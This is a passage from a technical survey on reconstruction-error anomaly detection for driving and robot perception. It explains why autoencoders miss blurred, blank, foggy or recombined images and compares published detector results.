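Whether the 36 alarms were a nuisance depends on how the car responds to them. Slowing down for strange lines on the road is sensible even if the lines would not have affected the steering network's output, but stopping on a motorway for the same reason could be dangerous.

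### Ranking against other detectors

Mittag and colleagues compared reconstruction error with seven other detectors on their simulated spacecraft landing. They tested nine kinds of anomaly, including sensor noise, a stuck engine control and a gradual change in how the craft responds, with 20 episodes of each. The autoencoder came fifth out of eight, with an average AUROC of 0.705. It was not the best detector for any of the anomalies.

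The best detector, a group of networks that predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, scored 0.874. Ensemble disagreement, which trains several such networks and measures how much their predictions differ, scored 0.720, barely better than the autoencoder. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation is from the average normal observation while allowing for correlations, scored 0.649. Here it used the raw measurements, but image detectors usually apply it to an embedding (a trained network's summary of the image as a list of numbers), so this result is weak evidence of how well embedding distance works.

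The autoencoder would have been impractical at high sensitivity. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal steps, it flagged 67% of the normal ones on average. At the same detection rate, ensemble disagreement flagged 64% and the best detector 38%.

One of the anomalies was a delay, which replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed observation is normal on its own, so a detector that looks at one observation at a time can't detect the delay. Even the best detector had an AUROC of only 0.697. A car could have the same problem if its camera feed lagged by half a second. Every frame would show an ordinary road and have a low reconstruction error, but the car would be steering based on where it was half a second earlier.

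Mittag and colleagues also found a problem in testing such monitors. Their anomalies always began a third of the way through an episode. If a detector's scores rise as a landing progresses, they will be higher after that point even when nothing is wrong. To avoid this, the researchers compared each abnormal score with the score at the same step of a normal episode. For one detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, this change reduced the average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539. A driving test has the same problem if the rain always starts late in the drive or on the same stretch of road.

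This ranking is for spacecraft measurements, not images. But on Ward and colleagues' two-armed robot, reconstruction error also did much worse than a score based on predicting the next observation.

### Real cameras on robot arms

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding distance on a robot arm that reaches for a door handle. The monitor turns each image from a camera on the robot's wrist into an embedding and measures the distance to the most similar embedding from normal runs. The results show the difficulties of using any image monitor on a real robot, although the paper did not test reconstruction error.

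The test set had 467 labelled frames, of which 96 showed an anomaly, such as a hand in front of the camera or an arm that had strayed off course. The monitor caught 82.3% of these, with a precision of 73.8%. That corresponds to 79 anomalous frames caught and 28 false alarms among the 371 normal frames, a false positive rate of about 7.5%. The threshold was chosen using labelled examples of similar anomalies, an advantage that a monitor calibrated only on normal images doesn't have.

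Many of the false alarms came from frames blurred by the robot's own movement. The monitor checks each frame separately, so averaging over a few frames might have removed some of these alarms. Averaging would not have prevented the most serious misses, in which the gripper hit the door handle and the monitor still classified the images as normal. Santhanam and colleagues suggest adding force or sound measurements to detect collisions.

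The alarms were still useful because the robot had safe ways to respond. It first paused for a few seconds, then moved slightly, and finally tried again from a new starting position. When the researchers interfered with the task, the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with the monitor and in none without it. In a second task, placing an object in a bowl, a more general control network succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts with the monitor and 12 without it. That difference is too small to show that the monitor helped. The general network could often recover by itself, for example by moving slowly until the obstruction had gone.

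False alarms cost little here, since the robot could stop and start again at any time. A car in traffic cannot.

### Watching the robot's decisions

Some researchers monitor the controller's actions instead of its images. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) objects to both reconstruction error and embedding distance because a difference in the images may not lead to failure. He and his colleagues first described his alternative, Sentinel, in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. It has two parts.

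The first part, called STAC, relies on the fact that many robot controllers plan several actions at a time. Plans made shortly after each other overlap, and they should match on the steps they share. If one plan goes left around an obstacle and the next goes right, the robot may hit it. STAC measures how much the overlapping plans differ and adds this up over the run. The alarm threshold comes from successful runs, so STAC needs no examples of failure either.

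However, a robot can also do the wrong thing consistently, such as placing an object in the wrong spot. The second part gives a video of the run to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. In Agia's tests the model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow for a car about to leave the road. Together, the two parts caught over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks.

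A newer comparison is less favourable to STAC. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside monitors that look for unfamiliar observations without reconstructing pixels. They also tested their own monitor, ReAP, which learns from both successful and failed runs. One part of ReAP estimates the risk of failure from the current image. The other predicts how the scene will change after the robot's next actions and estimates the risk of failure in the predicted scene.

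The table gives their results for three tasks on a real robot. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND (unfamiliar observations) | 0.664 | 0.721 | 0.695 |
| LogpZO (unfamiliar observations) | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
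| STAC (inconsistent actions) | 0.613 | 0.721 | 0.546 |
| ReAP (learns from failures) | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

STAC was no better than the monitors of unfamiliar observations on any of the three tasks, but it is only half of Sentinel and was not designed to catch consistent mistakes. Results for the monitors of unfamiliar observations varied widely. In simulation, RND had a balanced accuracy of 0.874 with one controller on one task and 0.585 with another controller on a different task. A good result for one robot is therefore weak evidence that the same monitor will work on another.

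Liu and colleagues also examined why familiarity is a poor guide to failure. They used DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, to embed images from successful and failed runs, then plotted the embeddings. These grouped mainly by task, and images from failed runs lay close to images from successful runs of the same task. For example, a failed attempt to stack plates still looks much like a successful one. Training on labelled successes and failures produced embeddings in which images from late in failed runs formed a clearer group of their own.

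Sometimes the current image contains no sign of the coming failure, because the robot is in an ordinary position and the deviation becomes visible only once it starts a bad move. To test how much the planned actions matter, Liu and colleagues gave ReAP's predictor actions from a different run of the same task. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665, and to 0.603 when they retrained it without action information.

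ReAP's advantage depends on having recordings of failed runs. It is easy to record a robot arm dropping a cube many times, but nobody can collect real car crashes this way. Crashes can be simulated, but a monitor trained on them might learn how the simulator looks instead of what leads to a crash. An autoencoder needs only normal images for training, so it doesn't require recordings of failures, but its reconstruction error can't distinguish dangerous unfamiliar images from harmless ones.

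## Abnormal images that the autoencoder has learned to reproduce by accident

An autoencoder can also accurately reconstruct an image that is clearly outside its training distribution, so the error is low. Yoon and colleagues call this outlier reconstruction.

An autoencoder can learn to reproduce abnormal images because training lowers the error on nominal images but does nothing to raise it on others. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the problem in terms of the region of inputs whose error is below some threshold. Training makes this region cover the nominal data, but the region can extend well beyond them.

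Yoon and colleagues contrast this with models that assign probabilities. Probabilities have to add up to one, so making the training images more probable makes other images less probable. Reconstruction errors have no fixed total, and a network that copied every input would have zero error everywhere. (A VAE is a probability model and still rebuilds outliers, for reasons that were unclear to Yoon and colleagues in 2021.)

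### Straight lines that continue past the data

The simplest case uses the earlier two-pixel images, in which both pixels are always equally bright. Suppose the training images are the points $(s, s)$ with $s$ between 0 and 1. A linear encoder can take the average of the two pixels, $z = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, and the decoder can output $(z, z)$. The images (1, 1) and (100, 100) then have the codes 1 and 100, and both come back unchanged with zero error, although (100, 100) is 140 units from the nearest training image. The image (0.4, 0.6) is far closer to the training data, but it comes back as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.01.

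The same thing happens in any linear autoencoder. Let $a = \mu + v$, where $\mu$ is the average training image and $v$ is any combination of the learned directions. The projection $P$ leaves $v$ unchanged, so the reconstruction is

$$a' = \mu + P(a - \mu) = \mu + Pv = \mu + v = a,$$

and the error is zero. Nothing limits the length of $v$. If every training image lies within a distance $R$ of $\mu$, making $v$ longer than $R + \delta$ puts $a$ more than $\delta$ away from all of them. Bouman and Heskes give a version of this proof that builds on work from 1988.

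A camera with pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot produce the image (100, 100), but the failure also occurs within that range. If the training images all had a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, the network would still rebuild (0.95, 0.95) exactly.

Most image networks are nonlinear, and they commonly use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. The whole network therefore applies a single linear map within any region of inputs where no unit switches on or off. Far enough in any given direction, no more units switch, so the same linear map applies to all inputs beyond that point.

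In the two-pixel example, changing the encoder to $z = \max(0, (x_1 + x_2)/2)$ does not affect the reconstruction of (100, 100). The image (−100, −100) is now reconstructed as (0, 0), so the failure remains only on the positive side.

A linear map does not have to reproduce its input, so the error can still grow outside the data. Suppose that the residual at the last switching point is $r$, and that the image then moves a distance $t$ in the direction $v$, now a vector of length 1. If $W$ is the matrix of the last linear map, the new residual is

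$$r + t\,(v - Wv).$$

If $Wv = v$, the error stays the same however far the image moves along $v$. If $Wv = 0.9v$, the residual changes by 0.1 per unit of distance, so at a large distance $t$ the squared error is about 1% of what it would be if the network reproduced none of the movement.

Bouman and Heskes found that small ReLU autoencoders with a one-number code can reconstruct points well outside their training data with low error. They trained one on 100 points from a single cluster in the plane. On one side of the cluster, the network reconstructed points well outside the data almost perfectly, with a lower error than in much of the cluster itself. On the opposite side, the encoder and decoder no longer matched, but the error was still low enough to be a problem. When the training points lay along a parabola, the areas of low error outside the data were even larger. These areas extended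 in straight lines while the parabola curved away, so a new point that continued the pattern could have a higher error than one that departed from it.

A ReLU network's output can become nearly linear close to the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and then fitted straight lines to their outputs outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation. Their proof covers only infinitely wide two-layer networks, but networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way.

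Xu and colleagues also found that ReLU networks usually extrapolate badly, except when the function they are learning is linear and the training data cover enough directions. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, which is a linear function. ReLU autoencoders may therefore be particularly good at reconstructing abnormal images, which makes those images harder to detect from reconstruction error. However, the theorem does not account for a bottleneck, so it cannot be used to predict how well a given autoencoder will reconstruct them.

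### What sigmoid units change

A sigmoid unit outputs $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which levels off at 0 for very negative inputs and at 1 for very positive ones. If the hidden units are sigmoids, the reconstruction stays within a bounded range, so the error becomes large when the input moves far enough in any direction. When Bouman and Heskes trained a sigmoid autoencoder on the single cluster, the area of low error ended at about the outermost training points.

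They attribute the difference between the two kinds of unit to smoothness, since a ReLU has a sharp corner and a sigmoid does not. The sigmoid's levelling off is probably more important. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested a network with GELU units, which are smooth but resemble ReLUs. A single GELU unit approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other, but the whole network diverged from its target function on both sides. A smooth unit therefore may not behave like a sigmoid.

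Deep networks made entirely of sigmoids are hard to train, so image autoencoders usually have ReLUs inside and a sigmoid only in the last layer, where it keeps the output pixels between 0 and 1. Bouman and Heskes expect the problem to be less severe in such networks than in purely ReLU ones. The sigmoid prevents the network from reproducing the point (100, 100), but it doesn't rule out any camera image, because their pixels are already between 0 and 1.

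### Images between two groups

Sigmoids also don't prevent failures on images that lie between groups of training images. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a one-number code on points from two separate patches in the plane. Its reconstruction error was smaller for some points in the empty space between the patches than for some of the training points.

This is hard to avoid because a decoder is continuous: a small change in the code makes a small change in the output. If the code can move smoothly from a value used for one group to a value used for the other, the output has to pass through the images in between. The learned range therefore can't consist of two separate pieces unless the set of possible codes is also split.

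An image in the gap between training clusters can have a high error even if it is in the learned range, because a nonlinear encoder may not give it the right code. One network may therefore reproduce an abnormal image that another does not. In tests by Bouman and Heskes, a sigmoid autoencoder trained on two clusters had a strip between them where the error was lower than for many, but not all, of the training points.

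For example, an autoencoder trained on drives at noon and at midnight might accurately reconstruct images of dusk without having seen any. This would be convenient if the steering network could also handle dusk, but otherwise dangerous.

### A non-digit that scores better than every digit

Bouman and Heskes looked for these failures in a convolutional autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits. The autoencoder's code had only two numbers, so they could search it with a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder, and measured the reconstruction error.

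One area of low error was well away from the codes of the training digits. The image decoded from the point (−4.2, −5.2) shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47, about 600 times as high, so any threshold that flagged this image would also flag every training digit.

A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, accurately reproduced an image that mixed features of both digits. The image was decoded from the border between the two digits' codes. Its reconstruction error was 0.022, while the lowest error on a training digit was 1.61.

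The paper defines the error as a mean over pixels, but a mean of 8.47 is impossible for pixels between 0 and 1. These figures are presumably sums over the 784 pixels, which would make the mean squared error about 0.011 for the best training digit and about 0.00002 for the non-digit. The ratio between them is the same either way.

These examples show that the failure is possible, but a real image would have a higher error. Both images came out of the decoder, so it could produce every detail in them. A camera would at least add noise, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would add about 2 to the sum. Only the first image would then still have a lower error than every training digit. The two-number code also makes ordinary digits hard to rebuild, which is partly why their errors are so high.

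Bouman and Heskes note that the problem did not appear in every case. It depended on the digits chosen and on the network's random initial weights, and areas of low error sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Some of these areas were harmless. At the edge of the 1s, for example, the autoencoder accurately rebuilt a diagonal 1 of a kind that was rare in training, which is what a user would want.

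### A learned range that is too large or too small

Yamaç and colleagues offer an account that covers both kinds of failure, extrapolation and interpolation. They treat the nominal data as several groups, each of which varies along its own set of directions, and define three sets:

- The union contains every image that belongs to at least one group.
- The join contains every image that combines the groups' directions, including combinations that never occur in the nominal data.
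- The meet contains only the variation that all the groups share.

Suppose a building shades the left half of the road in some training images and the right half in others, but no training image has both halves shaded. The union contains images with one half shaded, and the join also contains images with both halves shaded, as at the entrance to a tunnel.

A linear autoencoder that reproduces shade on the left and shade on the right also reproduces the tunnel, which combines them. Let $a$ be the change that shade on the left makes to the ordinary image, and let $b$ be the change that shade on the right makes. If the autoencoder's linear map $P$ reproduces each change exactly, then $P(a+b) = Pa + Pb = a + b$, so it also reproduces their sum. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. The learned range is too large, so the autoencoder misses anomalies that combine familiar changes.

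The opposite failure, meet preference, occurs when the code is too narrow. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of images from four kinds of road. Overall brightness varies on all of them, with a variance of 0.010, and each road also has its own pattern of variation, with a variance of 0.030. Each of these patterns occurs in only a quarter of the images, so its variance over the whole training set is 0.0075. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code will therefore learn brightness and discard all four patterns, although each of them varies three times as much as brightness on its own road. In general, if the groups are equally common and their own patterns are perpendicular to one another, shared variation comes first whenever

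$$\sigma_W^2 > \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M},$$

where $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance in a shared direction, $\sigma_C^2$ is the variance in a group's own direction, and $M$ is the number of groups.

When normal images have high errors, a fixed threshold flags too many of them. Calibrating the threshold on normal images keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level, but it also raises the threshold, so the monitor misses more anomalies.

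Yamaç and colleagues illustrated this explanation with normal points on two crossing lines and abnormal points elsewhere in the same plane.

| Network | Mean error, normal | Mean error, abnormal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two-number code | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| ReLU, two-number code | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
| Linear, one-number code | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

The first network learned the whole plane and rebuilt everything well. The third rebuilt everything badly. The two lines share only a single point, so the third network's code was too narrow, and its failure doesn't strictly show a preference for the intersection of the lines. The ReLU network learned something close to the two lines and separated the points perfectly.

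The result shows that a nonlinear network can learn the right range, but this case was easy because the lines cross. A continuous decoder can move from one line to the other without leaving the nominal data, which it cannot do when the groups are separate.

### Real digits that slip through

Even without a search for special images, an autoencoder can reproduce ordinary handwritten digits that should count as abnormal. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder only on 0s. It reconstructed some other digits better than at least 48% of the 0s in the test set. They suggested that such images lie close to the learned surface but far from the part that the training images occupy.

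Yoon and colleagues left out one digit at a time and trained an autoencoder on the other nine. The AUROC was 0.902 when they left out 8 but 0.131 when they left out 1, so the autoencoder usually rebuilt the unfamiliar 1s better than the familiar digits. Their explanation is that the network learns to rebuild parts of an image separately and cannot detect whether the combination is valid. A 1 is a stroke that also occurs in other digits. It also has few white pixels, which leaves less for the network to get wrong.

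Denouden and colleagues got almost the opposite result in the reverse test, where they trained only on 1s. The AUROC for detecting other digits was at least 0.998 at every code width they tried, from 2 to 798 numbers. A network that has learned only single strokes evidently cannot build the other digits from them.

Code width mattered much more when Yoon and colleagues left out the 9s. The AUROC was 0.626 with a two-number code, 0.825 with eight numbers, and 0.506 with 64. This fits the idea that the learned range can be too small or too large, although a wide code also makes the input easier to copy. The comparison used the 9s, so an engineer could not have found the best width from nominal images alone.

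Yamaç and colleagues returned to the case of 4s, 5s and 7s. Their model has a second stage that processes the code from the first. They raised an alarm if either the image error or the change in the code was too large. Together, the two thresholds flagged about 5% of normal digits. The table gives averages over 12 runs.

| Unfamiliar digit | Flagged by the image error | Missed by both scores |
|---|---|---|
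| 0 | 95.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 87.6% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 87.0% |

Yamaç and colleagues use the join to explain why the results for 1 and 8 differ. A 1 lies close to the range that covers 4, 5 and 7, so the first stage keeps its unusual features and the image error stays low. The second score, which is based on the code, flagged 57.6% of the 1s. An 8 lies mostly outside this range, so the first stage removes its unusual features and leaves something like a 5. This makes the image error high but leaves little for the second score to detect, and it flagged only 12.4% of the 8s. These figures are for the complete two-stage model, so a plain autoencoder's might differ.

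The 9s need another explanation, because the second score flagged only 4.9% of them. A 9 can differ from a 4 by one short stroke that closes the top, so it may be close to the nominal data. Yamaç and colleagues prove that if a learned range contains all the nominal images, an image's distance from that range cannot exceed its distance from the nearest nominal image. Even an ideal projection would therefore give such a 9 a small error. An image of an ordinary road with a small obstacle on it would have a small error for the same reason.

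### From digits to camera footage

Digits make these failures unusually easy to produce. They are a few white strokes on black, and a network can recombine strokes without having to reproduce texture, shadows or sensor noise. A constructed image is also unlikely to appear in front of a camera by chance, although an attacker who knew the autoencoder could try to create one. But an unfamiliar scene can go undetected without matching the learned range exactly, because its error only has to fall below the threshold.

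Road scenes consist of reusable parts. A car driving towards the camera on the wrong side of the road has the same front, wheels and windscreen as ordinary oncoming traffic. An autoencoder that rebuilds each part of the image separately might reproduce it well. In a similar test, Yoon and colleagues trained on all ten digits, then tested on images that joined the top half of one digit to the bottom half of another. The AUROC for detecting these images was 0.761, and only 0.523 for digits with one half missing.

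Experiments with photographs have given mixed results. Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders on small colour photographs and tested them on portraits of celebrities. The AUROC was 0.655 with one training set and 0.325 with another. The plain autoencoder that did slightly worse than guessing on rain also used photographs. But SelfOracle's VAE did well on simulated drives, so weather changes can reliably raise the error under some conditions.

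*The model is the message* (2025), which deals with images from planetary science, is more encouraging. In its "sunflower test", convolutional autoencoders received completely unfamiliar input and produced output that resembled their training data instead. Monitors rely on this behaviour. The paper still recommends carefully designed scores for finding anomalies. It also warns against pretraining on varied images from Earth if the aim is to find new features on Mars, because those features may be common on Earth. A driving monitor could have the same problem, because training on more varied footage would reduce false alarms but could also teach the autoencoder to reconstruct the scenes it is supposed to flag.

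### Why tests on known anomalies are not enough

In the model of Yamaç and colleagues, the image error caught an average of 90.5% of 0s, 2s, 3s and 8s, but an average of only 11.2% of 1s and 9s at the same threshold. An engineer who had tested the model only on the first four digits might have thought it was good enough.

More test images of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent snow scenes, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of similar snow scenes. That result puts no limit on the miss rate for fog or a fallen tree, because two autoencoders can produce the same output for every training and test image and still differ on other images.

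A good average can also hide failures within the test set. Denouden and colleagues' autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.979 even though it rebuilt some other digits better than it rebuilt nearly half of the 0s. Reporting each condition separately would help, but only for the conditions someone thought to include.

The difficulty remains with larger, more realistic images. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that the detectors of the time performed close to chance on realistic, high-dimensional images. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no algorithm can have a guarantee that covers many kinds of unfamiliar data, rather than only specified ones, and holds for all distributions. A guarantee therefore needs assumptions about the unfamiliar data, and nominal images alone cannot confirm them.

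Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching a trained autoencoder for images that it rebuilds but should not be able to. If the code has two numbers, a grid search with 100 values for each has to check 10,000 points. With 100 numbers, it would have to check $10^{200}$, so they suggest following the gradient of the error towards low values instead. Finding such an image proves that the autoencoder has a blind spot, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

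## Blurred, plain and copied images that score as normal or better

Blurring an ordinary photograph can be enough to produce an image that an autoencoder rebuilds too well. A network with a wide code may copy almost any photograph, sharp or blurred, while one with a narrow code may rebuild only coarse structure, in which case it does best on images with little fine detail. Yamaç and colleagues included a network of each kind in their degradation test, and neither could reliably detect blur.

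### A wide code and a narrow code

Yamaç and colleagues trained the plain autoencoder in this test on 8,693 clean photographs. Its code has nine numbers for every two-by-two block of pixels, which contains twelve colour values, so the code is three quarters the size of the image.

Their VAE was the pretrained autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with no further training. It has about 100 times as many weights as the plain autoencoder, but its code has only four numbers for each block of eight by eight pixels, about 2% of the size of the image. Its training images probably included some blurred and rainy ones, so the degraded images may not have been out-of-distribution for it.

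The paper gives reconstruction quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. For pixels between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\,\log_{10} E(x),$$

where $E(x)$ is the mean squared error. An error of 0.01 is 20 decibels and an error of 0.001 is 30. A higher number therefore means a better reconstruction, and every 10 decibels is a tenfold change in the error.

Yamaç and colleagues used one frame from each of 200 video clips, both clean and with five levels of motion blur. The plain autoencoder reached 63.0 decibels on the clean frames and 62.7 on the most blurred ones. In both cases, a typical pixel was off by less than a fifth of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale.

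The VAE's reconstructions improved from 27.6 decibels on the clean frames to 37.0 on the most blurred ones. This 9.4-decibel gain means the squared error fell by a factor of $10^{0.94}$, or about nine, from roughly 0.0017 to 0.0002.

Moderate blur can reduce the error this much. Suppose the blur scales the detail that the network cannot rebuild by a factor $c < 1$ and leaves everything else unchanged. The residual $r$ then becomes $cr$ and the error becomes $c^2E(x)$, so weakening the detail to a third reduces the error to a ninth.

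### Perfect on noise, reversed on blur

The table shows the average AUROC for each kind of degradation.

| Degradation | Test sets | Plain autoencoder | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Blur | 7 | 0.568 | 0.133 |
| Rain | 5 | 0.440 | 0.791 |
| Underwater | 3 | 0.295 | 0.449 |

Both networks detect noise almost perfectly, but when a blurred image is paired with a clean one, the VAE scores the blurred image as more normal about 87% of the time. The plain autoencoder is little better than guessing on blur. On rain, the VAE does better, probably because its narrow code cannot record the fine streaks.

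The plain autoencoder detects noise even though it copies most of it. The noise had a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels, which is a variance of about 0.0096 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the formula for linear networks, a code three quarters the size of the image should fail to reproduce a quarter of that variance, giving an error of about 0.0024, or 26.2 decibels. The measured value was 26.5 decibels. The error on the clean versions was so small that the noise still raised it more than a thousandfold.

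The averages also hide large differences within each kind of degradation. As motion blur increased from the lightest level to the strongest, the VAE's AUROC fell from 0.355 to 0.035. The frames on which a steering network would have the most trouble therefore got the monitor's most normal scores. The plain autoencoder's AUROC varied between 0.572 and 0.770, with no steady trend.

The AUROC also depends on the choice of normal images. Yamaç and colleagues compared another 200 blurred images with two sets of normal images. The plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.411 against the sharp versions of the same images and 0.162 against unrelated high-resolution photographs. The blurred images had the same errors both times, but the unrelated photographs were harder to rebuild than the sharp versions.

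All the rain and underwater tests used unrelated photographs of this kind, which the paper says generally contain finer detail. The low AUROCs may therefore be partly due to the plainer content of the degraded images. In fact, the least degraded underwater images had the lowest AUROCs of the three underwater sets, 0.163 for the plain autoencoder and 0.292 for the VAE. The blur results are more reliable because most compare two versions of the same scene.

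### Blank, dark and foggy frames

A lens cap or a thick layer of mud removes all the detail from an image. Yoon and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits accurately rebuilt an all-black image, which is unsurprising because digit images are mostly black background. The same network failed to rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it was not copying every input.

However, the same thing happened with photographs. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on images of uniform grey. The AUROC was 0.006, so nearly every grey image had a lower error than nearly every photograph. A second autoencoder, trained on a larger and more varied set of images, had an AUROC of 0.005. Both networks detected random noise perfectly, but a monitor like this would give a blank image from a dead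 camera one of its lowest errors.

Zhou points out that if no layer in a network adds a constant, an input of all zeros comes out as all zeros, so the network reproduces a black frame. If the network also uses only ReLU activations, multiplying every pixel by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c$, and the error becomes $c^2E(x)$. For example, an image with an error of 0.0040 would have an error of 0.00016 at a fifth of its brightness.

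Most networks do add constants, and the result then depends on the training images. In a linear autoencoder, the error of a black frame is

$$E(0) = \frac{1}{n}\,\|\mu - P\mu\|^2,$$

the squared length of the part of the average training image $\mu$ that lies outside the learned directions, divided by $n$. If all the training images were about equally bright, this can be large, because the network puts a bright sky into the reconstruction. That may be why SelfOracle's autoencoder had a high error at night. If the network has learned changes in overall brightness, the black frame comes back almost black. Training on varied brightness to reduce exposure jitter can therefore make a covered lens harder to detect.

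Fog has a similar effect. In a simple model, it mixes every pixel with the same light grey and leaves a fraction $c$ of the scene's contrast. If the network can reproduce the grey, the error again falls to $c^2E(x)$. With 30% of the contrast left, the error would be 9% of its value in clear air.

### Why simple images look familiar

Models that assign a probability density to each image show the same preference. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New photographs from CIFAR-10 took 3.46 bits on average, and the house numbers took 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the unfamiliar house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits.

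The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the result. The result appeared early in training, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. VAEs and a third type of model behaved the same way. But a model trained on house numbers did not give better scores to the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the effect does not apply to unfamiliar images in general.

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues attribute the problem to image complexity. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one of their experiments, which started with random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels. The simpler the image became, the higher its density could be.

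Later work found the same effect in newer models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects the densities from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* uses the term "complexity bias" for an autoencoder's accurate reconstruction of outliers that are simpler than its training data.

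Density and reconstruction error are different scores, so most of this evidence is indirect, and the direct evidence is mixed. With CIFAR-10 as normal and house numbers as abnormal, Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.175, meaning that the house numbers usually had the lower error. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, got an AUROC of 0.686 from a standard autoencoder on the same two collections. Whether abnormal images get lower error therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on the images.

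In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation based on the features that familiar and unfamiliar images share. Their VAEs have several layers of codes, with fine detail in the lower layers and overall content in the higher ones. They trained one VAE on pictures of clothing and another on handwritten digits, then gave both the same images. The two networks' outputs were strongly correlated in the early layers and much less so in the later ones. Edges and other simple features are evidently useful for both kinds of picture.

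The VAE trained on clothing rebuilt digits about as well as clothing. When Havtorn and colleagues had the network fill in the lower codes from the higher ones, instead of taking them from the image, the digits looked more like clothing. In a similar test with portraits, sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared. The network had learned what its training images usually contained, but this didn't show in ordinary reconstructions because the lower codes supplied the details.

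The two explanations are compatible, since a plain image needs only a few simple features. But Havtorn and colleagues' account also covers detailed images, such as unusual road scenes made up of familiar parts.

### Does a narrow code prevent copying?

*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) attributes many missed anomalies to copying, which it calls the "identical shortcut". If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $w$ and adds a constant $b$, training it to reproduce the input pushes $w$ towards the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, and $b$ towards zero. The layer then reproduces abnormal inputs as well as normal ones.

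The test used photographs of 15 kinds of factory product and material. The networks rebuilt features, the outputs of a pretrained image network, instead of pixels. When a single network covered all 15 kinds, the training error kept falling, but defect detection peaked and then became much worse. With a separate network for each kind, detection kept improving as the training error fell.

A monitor that covers city streets, motorways and tunnels, day and night, is more like the single network. If it had the same problem, an engineer who had only nominal images would see the error fall and might conclude that longer training was helping.

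Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, answer that this argument overlooks the width of the code. Suppose a linear layer $W_1$ compresses $D$ numbers to $d$, and another, $W_2$, expands them to $D$ again. Copying every input requires

$$W_1W_2 = I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a set of $D^2$ equations with $2Dd$ unknown weights. They argue that no solution exists if $d$ is less than $D/2$, because there are then more equations than unknowns. Linear algebra gives a stronger result. The product $W_1W_2$ has a rank of at most $d$ and the identity matrix has rank $D$, so exact copying is impossible whenever $d$ is less than $D$.

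However, a network doesn't have to copy every possible input to be useless as a monitor. Yamaç and colleagues' plain autoencoder loses about a quarter of random noise, yet it copies blurred frames almost perfectly. Photographs are easier to copy because they vary in far fewer ways than noise does. Cai, Chen and Cheng also acknowledge that networks with a narrow code still rebuild some abnormal regions.

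They therefore also recommend that the code carry all the information in normal images and nothing more. To test this, they tried eight code widths on four collections of medical images. The table gives the AUROC for five of the widths.

| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | Brain scans (BraTS2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
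| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
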